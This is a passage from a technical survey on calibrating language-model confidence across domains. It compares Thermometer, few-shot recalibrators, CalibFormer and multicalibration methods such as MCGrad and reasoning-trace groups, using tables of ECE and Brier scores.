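| FLAN-T5, MMLU | 0.181 | 0.093 | 0.080 | 0.063 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
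| FLAN-T5, BIG-bench | 0.192 | 0.121 | 0.078 | 0.043 | 0.48 | 0.77 |

Thermometer's share of 0.92 without target labels is among the best results in this field, and for Llama the ECE fell on all 57 subjects. But the pooled temperature already achieves 0.71, because Llama-2-Chat is overconfident almost everywhere. The pooled temperature's share is even higher for log loss, which fell from 1.760 to 1.253 with the pooled temperature, 1.220 with Thermometer and 1.205 with the oracle. The shares are therefore 0.91 for the pooled temperature and 0.97 for Thermometer.

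On BIG-bench, Thermometer did no better than the pooled temperature for Llama. The tasks there range from arithmetic and logical fallacies to film dialogue and digits drawn with text characters, and the number of options varies. A leave-one-out test is easier on MMLU, which has separate subjects for high-school and college physics, chemistry and biology, so when one of these is left out, a similar subject remains in the training set. Despite the variety of the BIG-bench tasks, Thermometer beat the pooled temperature on 20 of the 23 for FLAN-T5.

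Thermometer needs very little target data. Choosing the temperature from a single question gave an average ECE of 0.081 on MMLU, about the same as with 128 questions, presumably because one question is usually enough to recognise the subject. The network's architecture matters more, and a purely linear version had an ECE of 0.102. The method requires access to the model's activations, but a network trained on the 7B model also improved the calibration of the 13B and 70B models in the same family.

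### A temperature for every token

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, predict a temperature for each token from the model's activations. They train on one broad set of instructions and answers, a version of Alpaca, instead of on separate tasks. In the test described earlier, a temperature fitted on Alpaca made two of four models worse calibrated on exam questions. In this paper, a single temperature fitted on Alpaca lowered Llama-2-Chat 7B's ECE on MMLU only from 0.298 to 0.270, while the predicted temperatures lowered it to 0.125.

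More than half of this gain comes from an unusual training loss. It is the ordinary log loss when the model's top token is right, but it pulls the probabilities toward an even spread over all tokens when the top token is wrong. With ordinary log loss throughout, the ECE was 0.226. The weight on wrong tokens has to be chosen, and Xie and colleagues compared values for it on MMLU and TriviaQA, two of their three test sets, so the results are somewhat optimistic for a method meant to work without target labels.

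The improvements are also uneven. For Qwen-7B on TriviaQA, the ECE fell only from 0.272 to 0.254. For Llama-2-Chat 13B on the same questions, it fell from 0.150 to 0.061, but the Brier score stayed at 0.200. A single temperature gave that model a similar ECE of 0.065 and a better Brier score of 0.185.

### A recalibrator that reads twenty questions

Li and colleagues use a fine-tuned language model, LLaMA-7B, as the recalibrator. It takes 20 unlabelled questions and outputs a precision curve instead of a temperature. For each confidence threshold c, the curve gives the share of correct answers among those with confidence above c.

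Fifty-seven subjects are few examples for training a model of this size, so they create more by mixing:

1. Draw a number of domains at random, then the domains themselves and their proportions, such as 80% algebra and 20% virology.
2. Sample labelled questions in these proportions, and compute the true precision at ten thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0.
3. Show the recalibrator 20 of the questions without their labels, and train it to predict the ten values.
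4. Repeat for 20,000 mixtures.

The training loss is the squared error, multiplied by five when the predicted precision is too high. A system that overestimates its precision answers questions it should have declined, which is usually the worse mistake.

The curve lets a user find the lowest threshold that reaches a required precision. These are the results for PaLM2-Large on 2,000 new mixtures of MMLU subjects, with a target precision of 90%. "Success" is the share of mixtures on which the true precision reached the target.

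| Curve | Success | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One curve for all questions pooled | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Average of the subjects' curves | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Predicted from 20 questions | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| True curve | 1.00 | 0.85 |

The predicted curve succeeds most often, but mainly because it is conservative. When Li and colleagues trained the recalibrator with a symmetric loss, its success rate was 0.68, barely above the pooled curve's. An unbiased curve that is slightly wrong sets the threshold too low about half the time. A conservative curve avoids this by setting a higher threshold, which leaves fewer answers. A high success rate is not useful if the curve is so conservative that almost no answers remain. With LLaMA-65B and a target of 95%, the averaged curve succeeded on 99% of mixtures, but its recall was 0.02.

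The curve can also correct the confidences. If n(c) is the number of answers with confidence above c, the accuracy between two thresholds a and b is

[precision(a) · n(a) − precision(b) · n(b)] / [n(a) − n(b)].

Each confidence in the bin then becomes this accuracy. The gains in ECE were much smaller than Thermometer's:

| Model and data | Raw | Pooled temperature | Recalibrator | Oracle | Recovered share | Harm rate |
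|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM2-Large, MMLU | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.053 | 0.009 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| LLaMA-65B, MMLU | 0.109 | 0.099 | 0.074 | 0.016 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| PaLM2-Large, XNLI | 0.059 | 0.057 | 0.045 | 0.011 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| PaLM2-Large, XNLI, new domains | 0.064 | 0.061 | 0.049 | 0.011 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

For PaLM2-Large on MMLU, the raw scores did better than the recalibrated ones on more than a third of the mixtures. The first three rows test new mixtures of the training domains. Only the last row tests new domains, each a combination of a language and a genre, such as travel guides in French. The training data included 140 of the 150 combinations, so it probably covered each language and each genre in other combinations.

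### Why one method recovers 92% and the other 19%

Most of the difference comes from the models. Llama-2-Chat's errors are mostly in the same direction, so a pooled temperature removes most of them without any target data. PaLM2-Large was already well calibrated on average, and the pooled temperature left its ECE at 0.063. Its remaining errors had opposite signs in different subjects, so correcting them requires recognising the subject and knowing the model's error on it.

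A fairer comparison is how much of the gap between the pooled temperature and the oracle each method closes. On MMLU, Thermometer closes 72% of the gap for Llama (0.041 of 0.057) and 43% for FLAN-T5. On BIG-bench, it widens the gap for Llama by 7%. The few-shot recalibrator closes 19% for PaLM2-Large and 30% for LLaMA-65B. The two methods are much closer on this measure, but Thermometer's best result is still much higher.

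Some of the remaining difference comes from the oracles used for comparison. Thermometer's oracle is the best single temperature, which leaves an ECE of 0.062. The recalibrator's oracle is the true curve of the mixture, which can correct every bin separately and leaves almost no error, so the same improvement is a smaller share of what its oracle achieves.

Converting the curve into confidences also magnifies its errors. Suppose 60 answers have confidence above 0.8 and 40 have confidence above 0.9, with precisions of 0.80 and 0.90. The accuracy between the thresholds is (48 − 36) / 20 = 0.60. If the recalibrator predicts a precision of 0.77 instead of 0.80, the estimated accuracy between the thresholds falls to 0.51, so a 3-point error becomes a 9-point error. The asymmetric loss makes underestimates like this more likely, and it is better suited to choosing a threshold than to calibration.

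### Calibrators that never see the question

Thermometer and the few-shot recalibrator work by recognising the kind of question. Two papers from 2026 use only the model's scores, which should depend less on the topic.

Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, published in October, start from prompts that contain a few labelled examples of the task. Their calibrator, CalibFormer, uses these examples as a tiny validation set:

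1. The language model predicts the label of each example from the examples before it.
2. For each prediction, record the two highest probabilities, whether the previous prediction was right, the probability it gave to the true label, and the squared error of that probability.
3. A small transformer with 0.6 million parameters reads this sequence and outputs the probability that the model's next answer is right.

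They trained it on three language models and ten datasets, then tested it on eight new tasks with four new models. The table shows average ECEs with randomly chosen examples. The average for Gemini-2.5-flash covers four of the tasks.

| Model | Raw | Best temperature fitted on the examples | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.257 | 0.091 | 0.072 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.209 | 0.075 | 0.055 |
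| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.122 | 0.067 | 0.045 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.102 | 0.073 | 0.049 |

CalibFormer lowered the average ECE by 41% to 73% across tests, including those with examples chosen for their similarity to the question. However, it needs target labels, and a temperature fitted on the same labels achieves 55% to 90% of the improvement. The rest comes from what CalibFormer learned from other tasks. CalibFormer can also make calibration slightly worse when a model is already well calibrated. In one setting, it raised Qwen3.5-9B's ECE on product reviews from 0.043 to 0.063.

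Giving CalibFormer a numerical representation of the input text raised its average ECE from 0.054 to 0.085. With only ten training datasets, it apparently memorised which topics went with which errors, and this didn't carry over to new topics. Thermometer relies on the same kind of information but does well when the new subject is closely related to some of its training subjects.

In April, Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, tested how well a learned map transfers from a single task. They took ten kinds of uncertainty score, such as token probabilities, entropy and stated confidence, and trained a small network for each to turn the score into a probability of being correct. These are ECEs for Ministral-3-8B on three sets of factual questions, averaged over the ten scores:

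| Map fitted on | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on SciQ | Tested on PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 0.271 | 0.331 | 0.353 |
| TriviaQA | 0.096 | 0.133 | 0.260 |
| SciQ | 0.126 | 0.065 | 0.167 |
| PopQA | 0.206 | 0.188 | 0.138 |

When the oracle is the map fitted on the same dataset, the recovered share averages 0.63 over the six transfers and ranges from 0.37 to 0.86. The two lowest shares are for the transfers between TriviaQA and PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. The shares somewhat overstate how well the correction transfers, because several of the scores, including entropy, aren't probabilities, and any sensible conversion to probabilities would reduce their ECE.

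### How many domains, and how varied

A learned correction seems to need at least about ten labelled tasks. Shen and colleagues trained Thermometer on 5, 10, 25 or 56 MMLU subjects and found that it improved sharply between five and ten, then slowly and steadily. Halving CalibFormer's training data raised its ECE from 0.054 to 0.058. Four batches were enough for the cell images, though, perhaps because the batches differ in only a few ways.

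The training tasks need to cover the kinds of miscalibration the target may have. Dhar and colleagues checked this by summarizing each model-dataset pair by its average confidence and accuracy after each example, then plotting the pairs on a map. Training tasks from two models and five datasets left many of the new tasks outside the training region, while tasks from three models and ten datasets covered most of them. To widen the range further, they rescaled the training models' confidences and replaced some labels with artificial ones, simulating both well-calibrated and badly overconfident models.

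Strong models pose a separate problem because they make few mistakes on popular benchmarks, which gives a calibrator few examples of mistakes to learn from. *Pinocchio* (2026) therefore pools answers from several models, including weaker ones, on 20 benchmarks, some with questions about images. Adding the weaker models improved the calibrator's transfer to eleven models it was not trained on. Leaving benchmarks out of the training data lowered the AUROC on them by only 0.002 on average. But AUROC only measures ranking, so a calibrator could rank the answers to a new task perfectly and still be 20 points too confident about all of them.

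*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) argues that recalibration is necessary on each new dataset, citing a 2020 finding that language models needed it when the domain changed. That finding concerns older models and doesn't rule out predicting the correction. But the BIG-bench and PopQA results support the paper's argument when tasks are unlike those in the training data.

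Outside its training range, a predictor still outputs a number, which may be badly wrong. For example, Qwen2.5-7B needed a temperature about nine times as high on TruthfulQA as on school science questions. Both sets contain short, plain questions, so a predictor trained on school subjects would probably predict a temperature near 1 for TruthfulQA and leave the ECE almost unchanged.

One can test a predictor before relying on it by holding out whole families of related domains, such as all the science subjects, and counting how often it does worse than the pooled temperature. If it often does worse, the pooled temperature is the safer choice. Multicalibration, covered in the next section, instead looks for a single correction that works in every group.

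## Calibration within many groups at once

The methods in the last section predict a correction for each new domain. Multicalibration instead requires a single set of confidences that is right within every group in a chosen collection. The groups may overlap. For example, a support message could be in Spanish, from a new customer and under ten words long, and its confidence should be right on average for all three groups.

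Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced the idea as a fairness requirement, to stop models from neglecting parts of the population. Let f(x) be the predicted probability that an outcome y equals 1, for example that an answer is correct. In slightly simplified form, f is multicalibrated with tolerance α if, for every group S and every predicted value v,

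|average of y among members of S with f(x) = v, minus v| ≤ α.

The full definition exempts a small part of each group, since some combinations of group and confidence contain hardly any cases.

The mail filter in the first section, which gives invoices and complaints the same confidence of 0.8, fails this test. With these two groups, multicalibration requires confidences of 0.95 for invoices and 0.65 for complaints, which stay correct however the mix of messages changes. Calibration for every possible group would require perfect probabilities for every message. No one can learn those from a limited sample, so one has to choose the groups.

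### Patching one cell at a time

Call each combination of a group and a confidence value a cell. The basic algorithm repairs one cell at a time:

1. Start with any model's confidences.
2. In each cell, compare the average outcome with the confidence.
3. If a cell is off by more than the tolerance, replace its confidence with its average outcome. This is a patch.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no cell is off.

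This example is adapted from *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026). A model answers three equally common kinds of question. It is always right on kind 1 and always wrong on kinds 2 and 3, but its confidences on the three kinds are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.2. Group A contains kinds 1 and 3, and group B contains kind 2. After two patches, we add group C, which contains only kind 1. The tolerance is zero.

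| Patch | Confidences for kinds 1, 2 and 3 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.497 |
| Group B at 0.9 | 0.2, 0, 0.2 | 0.227 |
| Group A at 0.2 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.167 |
| Group C at 0.5 | 1, 0, 0.5 | 0.083 |
| Group A at 0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |

With only groups A and B, the loop stops after two patches. The confidence of 0.5 then matches the model's average accuracy in group A, but the model is always right on one half of the group and always wrong on the other. Adding group C exposes this difference. Patching group C leaves kind 3 as the only member of group A with a confidence of 0.5, so group A needs a second patch. A single pass through the groups isn't enough because a patch in one group can reveal an error in another.

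Each patch lowers the squared error. If a cell has confidence v and average outcome u, then within it

average of (y − v)² = average of (y − u)² + (u − v)².

Changing v to u removes the last term. If the cell holds a share m of all cases, the overall squared error falls by m(u − v)². For instance, the first patch lowers it by ⅓ × 0.9² = 0.27.

This also explains why the loop ends. Suppose we patch only cells that hold at least 1% of the cases and are off by more than 0.1. Each patch then lowers the squared error by at least 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001. The error is at most 1 and can't become negative, so the loop makes at most 10,000 patches.

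On real data, u is an estimate, so patching can fit noise. The risk is greater than for a fixed list of groups because each patch changes which cases share a confidence, so the data also determine which averages one checks next. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues control this with techniques from differential privacy, which limit how much any one case can influence the result. Practical versions usually stop when the loss on held-out data no longer falls.

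### Why it can survive a change in the inputs

As shown earlier, a target average under covariate shift equals a source average weighted by the importance weight w(x). Applied to the error y − f(x), this gives

average target error = source average of w(x) · (y − f(x)).

Let hⱼ(x) be 1 for members of group j and 0 for everyone else. Write the weight as a combination of the groups plus a remainder:

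w(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ · hⱼ(x) + r(x).

Multicalibration keeps the source average of hⱼ(x) · (y − f(x)) small for every group. If none of these averages exceeds ε in size, then

|average target error| ≤ ε · Σⱼ |aⱼ| + source average of |r(x)|.

The last term follows because y − f(x) always lies between −1 and 1. If the groups can represent the weight, r is zero and the target average is nearly right. The same argument applies separately to the cases at each confidence level, so calibration also carries over, though less precisely at levels that are rare in the target.

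Because the fit doesn't depend on the target, a single multicalibrated predictor can be used for many target populations. *Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) shows that its estimates can compete with those from propensity scoring, the standard way of weighting the source towards one particular target. Importance weighting has to estimate new weights for each target, while multicalibration only requires that those weights could be expressed using the groups.

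In the earlier example, if "easy" and "hard" are groups, the weight is exactly 0.25 times the easy group's indicator plus 4 times the hard group's. Patching gives confidences of 0.9 on easy inputs and 0.6 on hard ones, which average to the correct 0.66 on the target. But the 0.6 still comes from only 20 hard source cases, so the estimate of target accuracy is no more precise than with importance weights.

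Suppose the groups are short and long inputs, and hard inputs are equally common in both. A confidence of 0.84 for every input is perfectly multicalibrated on the source, but target accuracy is 0.66, so the calibration error is 0.18. The bound, 0.75, is loose here too. A remainder harms calibration only where it correlates with the model's errors, and checking this requires target labels.

Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) prove a stronger result in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*. With rich enough groups, a multicalibrated predictor's squared error on the target is within 3γ of the best possible. This requires a tolerance of γ⁶ / (256m²), where m is the number of distinct confidence values. With ten values and γ = 0.1, the tolerance is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹, and the guarantee still allows an excess squared error of up to 0.3. The theorem shows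 that more groups can in principle improve accuracy as well as calibration, but it gives no useful number for a real dataset.

*Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, May 2026) clarified which weights the method covers. Boosting builds a predictor by adding many small corrections, each aimed at the largest remaining error. Ye and Li prove that the resulting predictor is calibrated for everything that sums of these corrections can express, which may be much more than the original groups. How well the predictor transfers depends on how closely such sums can match the importance weight.

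### Calibration in several domains at once

The argument above fails under concept shift, because the label probabilities given the input change too. One possible remedy is to require calibration in each of several labelled domains in which those probabilities differ.

Wald and colleagues (2021), whose result Wu and colleagues extend, proved that exact calibration in every training domain is equivalent to a form of invariance in which the chance of each outcome, given the predictor's output, is the same in every domain. The hope is that this relation between output and outcome will also hold in new domains.

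The earlier cow and camel example shows how this can expose a misleading cue. Suppose one classifier uses the background, another uses the animal's shape, and both give every answer a confidence of 0.8.

| Accuracy | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Both pooled | New domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background classifier | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Shape classifier | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Both classifiers look calibrated on the pooled data, so a temperature fitted to that data would leave them unchanged, but only the shape classifier is calibrated in each domain. No single recalibration map can fix the background classifier, because the same 0.8 would have to become 0.9 in one domain and 0.7 in the other. Calibration in each domain therefore has to be considered during training or model selection. CLOvE, a training method based on this idea, adds a penalty for miscalibration in each domain.

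The test works only if the cue varies between the training domains. If 90% of the animals appeared against their usual background in both domains, a classifier that used only the background and had confidence 0.9 would pass, and the training data would contain no evidence against it.

### Groups that depend on the label

Wu and colleagues extend multicalibration to groups defined by the input and the outcome together. Domain 1 can then be described by how much more common each combination of input and label is there than in the pooled data. For the background classifier, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125 for correct answers and 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5 for wrong ones. The weighted average error on the pooled data is

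0.8 × 1.125 × (1 − 0.8) + 0.2 × 0.5 × (0 − 0.8) = 0.1,

which is exactly the classifier's underconfidence in domain 1. In practice, the ratios come from a second classifier that sees an input and its label and predicts the domain.

If the groups include the ratio for a target, and f is multicalibrated with tolerance α in a squared-error version of the definition, then

target squared error of f ≤ target squared error after the best recalibration map + 2√α.

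Recalibration alone could not improve the scores much, even with unlimited target labels. This guarantee covers only targets whose ratios the groups can express, so one has to anticipate the shift. It doesn't ensure accuracy, because a predictor that recalibration can't improve may still be uninformative. It is also weak unless α is tiny, since even α = 0.01 gives a margin of 0.2.

Some collections of groups also rule out every useful predictor. If "cases whose outcome is 1" were a group, calibration within it would require a confidence of 1 for all its members, which no model can achieve without knowing the outcomes in advance. Wu and colleagues show that using richer groups generally trades accuracy on the source for consistent behavior across domains.

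Their algorithm fits the outcomes within each confidence level using the grouping functions, then retrains the model to predict the fitted values from the inputs alone. They tested it on three regression tasks with real distribution shifts. They trained the reference model on data from the target.

| Task and measure | Ordinary training | CLOvE | Groups with labels | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
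| Income in new occupations, error | 0.487 | 0.455 | 0.428 | 0.332 |
| Poverty from satellite images, worst correlation | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Ship power use, error | 1.92 | not tested | 1.61 | 1.18 |

The new method's recovered share is about 0.4 for income and ship power. On the poverty task it is 0.09, which is well within the noise. These figures measure prediction error, so they show that the method can reduce this error under concept shift, but not that its confidences would be well calibrated.

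### Evidence against ordinary recalibration

In *When is multicalibration post-processing necessary?*, Hansen and colleagues (2024) found that isotonic regression, which uses no group information, was often competitive with algorithms designed for multicalibration. They also warned that multicalibration may reduce predictive performance.

Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) dispute both findings in *MCGrad*, based on a newer algorithm that their employer, Meta, uses in production. MCGrad works without a list of groups. It fits a series of small decision trees to the features and the current prediction, so the trees find the regions where the model is miscalibrated. It then repeats this with the corrected predictions as input, and stops when the loss on held-out data rises. If the first round raises that loss, it returns the original model.

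The comparison of methods used 11 public datasets of records such as census answers and loan applications, with logistic regression as the starting model. The table shows the average reduction in multicalibration error, which measures the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration in any group.

| Method | All groups the features can define | A short list of chosen groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56% | 54% |
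| A tree method that is told the groups | 12% | 51% |
| Original patching algorithm | 1% | 36% |
| Isotonic regression | 10% | 16% |

The original algorithm improved the groups it was given but barely helped elsewhere, and it lowered the average area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of ranking, from 0.668 to 0.637. These results partly support Hansen and colleagues' warning about older methods. MCGrad improved both ranking and log loss, but its trees can capture patterns that logistic regression misses, so some of the gain comes from using a better model.

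The production results are less open to this objection, because the first 27 models were already made of decision trees. All 27 had Platt scaling. In live tests, the MCGrad versions of 24 models did significantly better than the old versions and replaced them. On a second platform, Tax and colleagues compared 120 models with and without MCGrad. ECE fell for 86% of them, with a median reduction of 54%, while the median reduction in log loss was only 1.4%.

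ECE rose by at least 7.6% for the worst tenth of those models, and by at least 26% for the worst tenth in a later round with 65 models. Tax and colleagues inspected some of the failures and found that most came from mistakes in setting up the data, including training and test sets that were clearly from different populations. Such a mismatch is a distribution shift, and early stopping can't detect it because the held-out data come from the source. Tax and colleagues also acknowledge that MCGrad may do harm under concept shift.

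In a simulation by Ye and Li, a random forest often had a lower overall error than a linear model but a larger average error within groups defined by gender and ethnicity, so an accurate model may still need multicalibration. They also found that pushing multicalibration too far raised the overall error. The earlier proof that each patch lowers squared error assumes the averages are known. On a finite sample, later patches increasingly fit noise, which is why early stopping matters.

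### Grouping answers by topic or by reasoning

For a language model, the obvious groups are topics. Fedorova and colleagues (October 2026) added groups based on the model's written reasoning, or trace. They used Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, on four benchmarks: the multiple-choice MMLU and its harder version MMLU-Pro, and the short-answer TriviaQA and PopQA.

The raw confidence is P(True), computed for the model's finished answer. The topic groups came from clustering numerical representations of the questions, which gave 27 to 42 overlapping topics per benchmark. For the trace groups, a larger model, Gemma4-31B, answered ten yes/no questions about each trace, such as whether it expresses uncertainty, treats several answers as plausible, retracts an earlier claim or checks a key step. Gemma's input included neither the correct answer nor the raw confidence.

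Confidence that is calibrated within a topic can still be miscalibrated for groups of answers within that topic. Among MMLU answers on computer security with a topic-calibrated confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, average confidence was 76% and accuracy was 75%. But accuracy was only 50% for the about 34 answers where the model had seriously considered several options in its trace, and 91% for the other 53. The first group is small, so these figures are rough, but the gap is too large to be chance.

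The next table gives Brier scores on held-out questions from the same benchmark. "One group" means histogram binning on all answers together.

| Groups | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| One group | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Traces | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topics and traces | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

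Ordinary binning gives most of the improvement. Adding trace groups then helps more than adding topic groups on three of the four benchmarks. Trace groups seem to help mainly by separating right answers from wrong ones, since calibration error within topics was about the same with topic groups alone as with topic and trace groups together.

Some of the gain may come from Gemma acting as a second, stronger judge. When the much smaller Qwen3-4B answered the ten questions, trace groups alone did no better than topic groups on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, and worse on PopQA. Adding trace groups to topic groups still lowered the Brier score on every benchmark. Even simple text features, such as trace length and the frequency of words like "perhaps", beat topic groups on all benchmarks except PopQA.

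Fedorova and colleagues also tried to predict which responses people had labelled unsafe. On this task, topic groups had a Brier score of 0.107, compared with 0.118 for groups based on the ten trace questions. Adding five questions written for safety lowered the trace groups' score to 0.108, and using all groups together gave 0.102. The best trace questions therefore depend on the task.

### All twelve transfers

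For every pair of benchmarks, they then fitted the groups and corrections on one and applied them unchanged to the other. The last column is the reference, where both kinds of group were fitted on the target's own labels.

| Fitted on → tested on | Raw | One group | Topics | Traces | Both | Both, fitted on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro → MMLU | 0.233 | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.118 | 0.119 | 0.112 |
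| TriviaQA → MMLU | 0.233 | 0.195 | 0.185 | 0.128 | 0.130 | 0.112 |
| PopQA → MMLU | 0.233 | 0.439 | 0.432 | 0.240 | 0.269 | 0.112 |
| MMLU → MMLU-Pro | 0.359 | 0.187 | 0.171 | 0.147 | 0.147 | 0.139 |
| TriviaQA → MMLU-Pro | 0.359 | 0.255 | 0.246 | 0.164 | 0.168 | 0.139 |
| PopQA → MMLU-Pro | 0.359 | 0.461 | 0.459 | 0.323 | 0.337 | 0.139 |
| MMLU → TriviaQA | 0.294 | 0.259 | 0.272 | 0.184 | 0.190 | 0.163 |
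| MMLU-Pro → TriviaQA | 0.294 | 0.247 | 0.245 | 0.174 | 0.176 | 0.163 |
| PopQA → TriviaQA | 0.294 | 0.319 | 0.271 | 0.208 | 0.212 | 0.163 |
| MMLU → PopQA | 0.382 | 0.464 | 0.468 | 0.245 | 0.259 | 0.109 |
| MMLU-Pro → PopQA | 0.382 | 0.437 | 0.366 | 0.203 | 0.204 | 0.109 |
| TriviaQA → PopQA | 0.382 | 0.242 | 0.220 | 0.159 | 0.169 | 0.109 |

With the last column as the oracle, the results are:

| Groups | Median recovered share | Harm rate |
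|---|---|---|
| One group | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Topics | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Traces | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Both | 0.79 | 0.08 |

Topic groups had a clear advantage over ordinary binning on the same benchmark but lose most of it under transfer, while trace groups keep their advantage. Adding topics to the trace groups makes the result slightly worse in eleven of the twelve transfers.

The transfer from MMLU to PopQA is among the hardest. Qwen3-8B answers 83% of MMLU questions correctly but only 21% of PopQA questions. Corrections fitted on MMLU therefore reflect a model that is usually right. Corrections that use topic groups raise the Brier score on PopQA from 0.382 to 0.468, while those that use trace groups lower it to 0.245. Corrections fitted on PopQA itself with both kinds of group give 0.109.

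Fedorova and colleagues tentatively suggest that trace groups transfer better because their definitions, such as "the trace expresses uncertainty", mean the same thing on any benchmark. A PopQA question about a film director, by contrast, has to be grouped with the MMLU topics that look most similar, and the model's accuracy on those topics is weak evidence of its accuracy on film directors. The errors were also similar across subjects. In all six MMLU topics that the paper plots for raw confidences above 0.9, ordinary binning was overconfident when the trace expressed uncertainty and underconfident when it didn't.

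The covariate shift argument suggests another reason to prefer trace groups to topic groups. Suppose hedged answers are right 55% of the time and the rest 90%, and the share of hedged answers rises from 20% on the source to 80% on the target. With trace groups, average confidence falls from 0.83 to 0.62, matching the drop in accuracy, without any new labels. Topic groups can't capture this change if the model hedges more within every topic.

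But the rates within trace groups can also change. In the transfer from MMLU to PopQA, the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy within topics was still about 0.38 with trace groups. Giving every PopQA answer a confidence of 0.21, the model's accuracy there, would give a Brier score of 0.166, much better than 0.245. Trace groups beat such a constant in eight of the twelve transfers, and topic groups beat it in only one. A rough estimate of target accuracy can therefore work better than a detailed correction from a very different source.

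### The cost of more groups

Multicalibration needs far more labels than fitting a single temperature. Estimating accuracy to within 10 percentage points at one confidence level in one group takes up to about 100 labels. With ten confidence levels and a group that makes up 5% of the data, that means 1,000 labels in the group and 20,000 overall, even if the group's cases are spread evenly over the levels. Overlapping groups can share labels, so the number of groups matters less than the size of the smallest one. In Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' bound, the required sample grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but halving the smallest group's share multiplies the sample by 2.8, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by 45.

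Choosing the groups is also difficult. Tax and colleagues report that many engineers at Meta struggled to define them, which is the main reason MCGrad requires only features. But a method that finds groups in the source data identifies regions where the model is wrong now, which may not be the ones that become common later. For transfer, the most useful groups are those whose frequency is likely to change, such as groups defined by customer type, language or device.

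Adding a group can make the predictions worse. In another example adapted from Fedorova and colleagues, the true chances for three kinds of question are 1, 0 and 0.6, and the confidences are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. If the only group contains kinds 1 and 2, patching gives 1, 0 and 0.2, and the mean squared distance from the true chances is 0.053. If a group containing all three kinds is added, the patch with the largest immediate gain moves kinds 1 and 3 to 0.8, where kind 2 already is. Kinds 1 and 2 now have the same confidence and no group separates them, so the loop ends at 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, and the distance is 0.167. One should therefore check each added set of groups on held-out labels.

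Held-out source labels can't reveal a shift along a feature that no group describes. For example, if a company defines groups by language and customer type, and a software update makes one product fail in a new way, the confidences may be wrong within every group. Fedorova and colleagues' main caveat is similarly that the calibration data must represent the domain where the predictor will be used. They suggest online multicalibration for cases where labels arrive over time, so that the groups' corrections keep being adjusted while the predictor is in use.

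## How far a handful of target labels goes

A few target labels remove the need to assume a particular kind of shift, but sampling error becomes the main problem. If a model's true accuracy is 70%, its measured accuracy on n random cases has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / n). The standard error is 0.11 for 16 labels, 0.05 for 100 and 0.02 for 400.

Suppose a model gives every answer the same confidence c, its true accuracy is a, and we replace c with the accuracy measured on n target labels. The Brier score exceeds its lowest possible value by

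(c − a)² before the correction, and a(1 − a) / n on average after it.

The correction therefore helps on average only if the existing gap is larger than the standard error of the fit. For a true accuracy of 70%:

| Gap between confidence and accuracy | Labels needed to break even | Labels needed to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.20 | 6 | 21 |
| 0.10 | 21 | 84 |
| 0.06 | 59 | 234 |
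| 0.03 | 234 | 934 |

Li and Yang (2026), in *Recalibrating Many Questions with Few Labels*, prove a general version of this rule for many related tasks with n labels each. If a task's ideal map differs from the shared one by an offset of up to τ, learning the offset adds about 1/n to the Brier score, and ignoring it adds up to τ². The best method adds only the smaller of these two amounts.

### Why 16 labels helped and 20 did harm

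In the audit of language models as judges, a temperature fitted on 16 target labels lowered the Brier score by 0.171, with a harm rate of 0.09, but in tests of the few-shot recalibrator, a temperature fitted on 20 labels made calibration worse.

The rule explains most of the difference. Raw ECE averaged 0.393 in the audit, more than three times the standard error of 0.11. In the recalibrator's tests, raw ECE was about 0.06, below the standard error of 0.10 for 20 labels. In the simple model above, using 20 labels to correct a gap of 0.06 would make the gap larger in 47% of samples and nearly triple the average squared gap, from 0.0036 to 0.0105.

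The fitting criterion may also matter. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* fits its maps by log loss. Choosing the temperature with the lowest ECE on 20 cases would be riskier, because ECE on so few cases is mostly noise. With ten bins of two cases each, and confidence and accuracy both near 0.7, a perfectly calibrated model has an average measured ECE of 0.29. But log loss would not have solved the problem, since it relies on the same 20 outcomes. When all answers have the same confidence, both criteria give the same temperature. The choice of metric doesn't explain the difference either, because the 16-label temperature also lowered ECE in the audit, from 0.393 to 0.254.

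### The audit's comparison of methods

These are the results for the eight main judges on Qwen's answers, with 95% intervals in brackets. "Pooled" means fitted on all domains except the target.

| Map | Change in Brier score | ECE | Harm rate |
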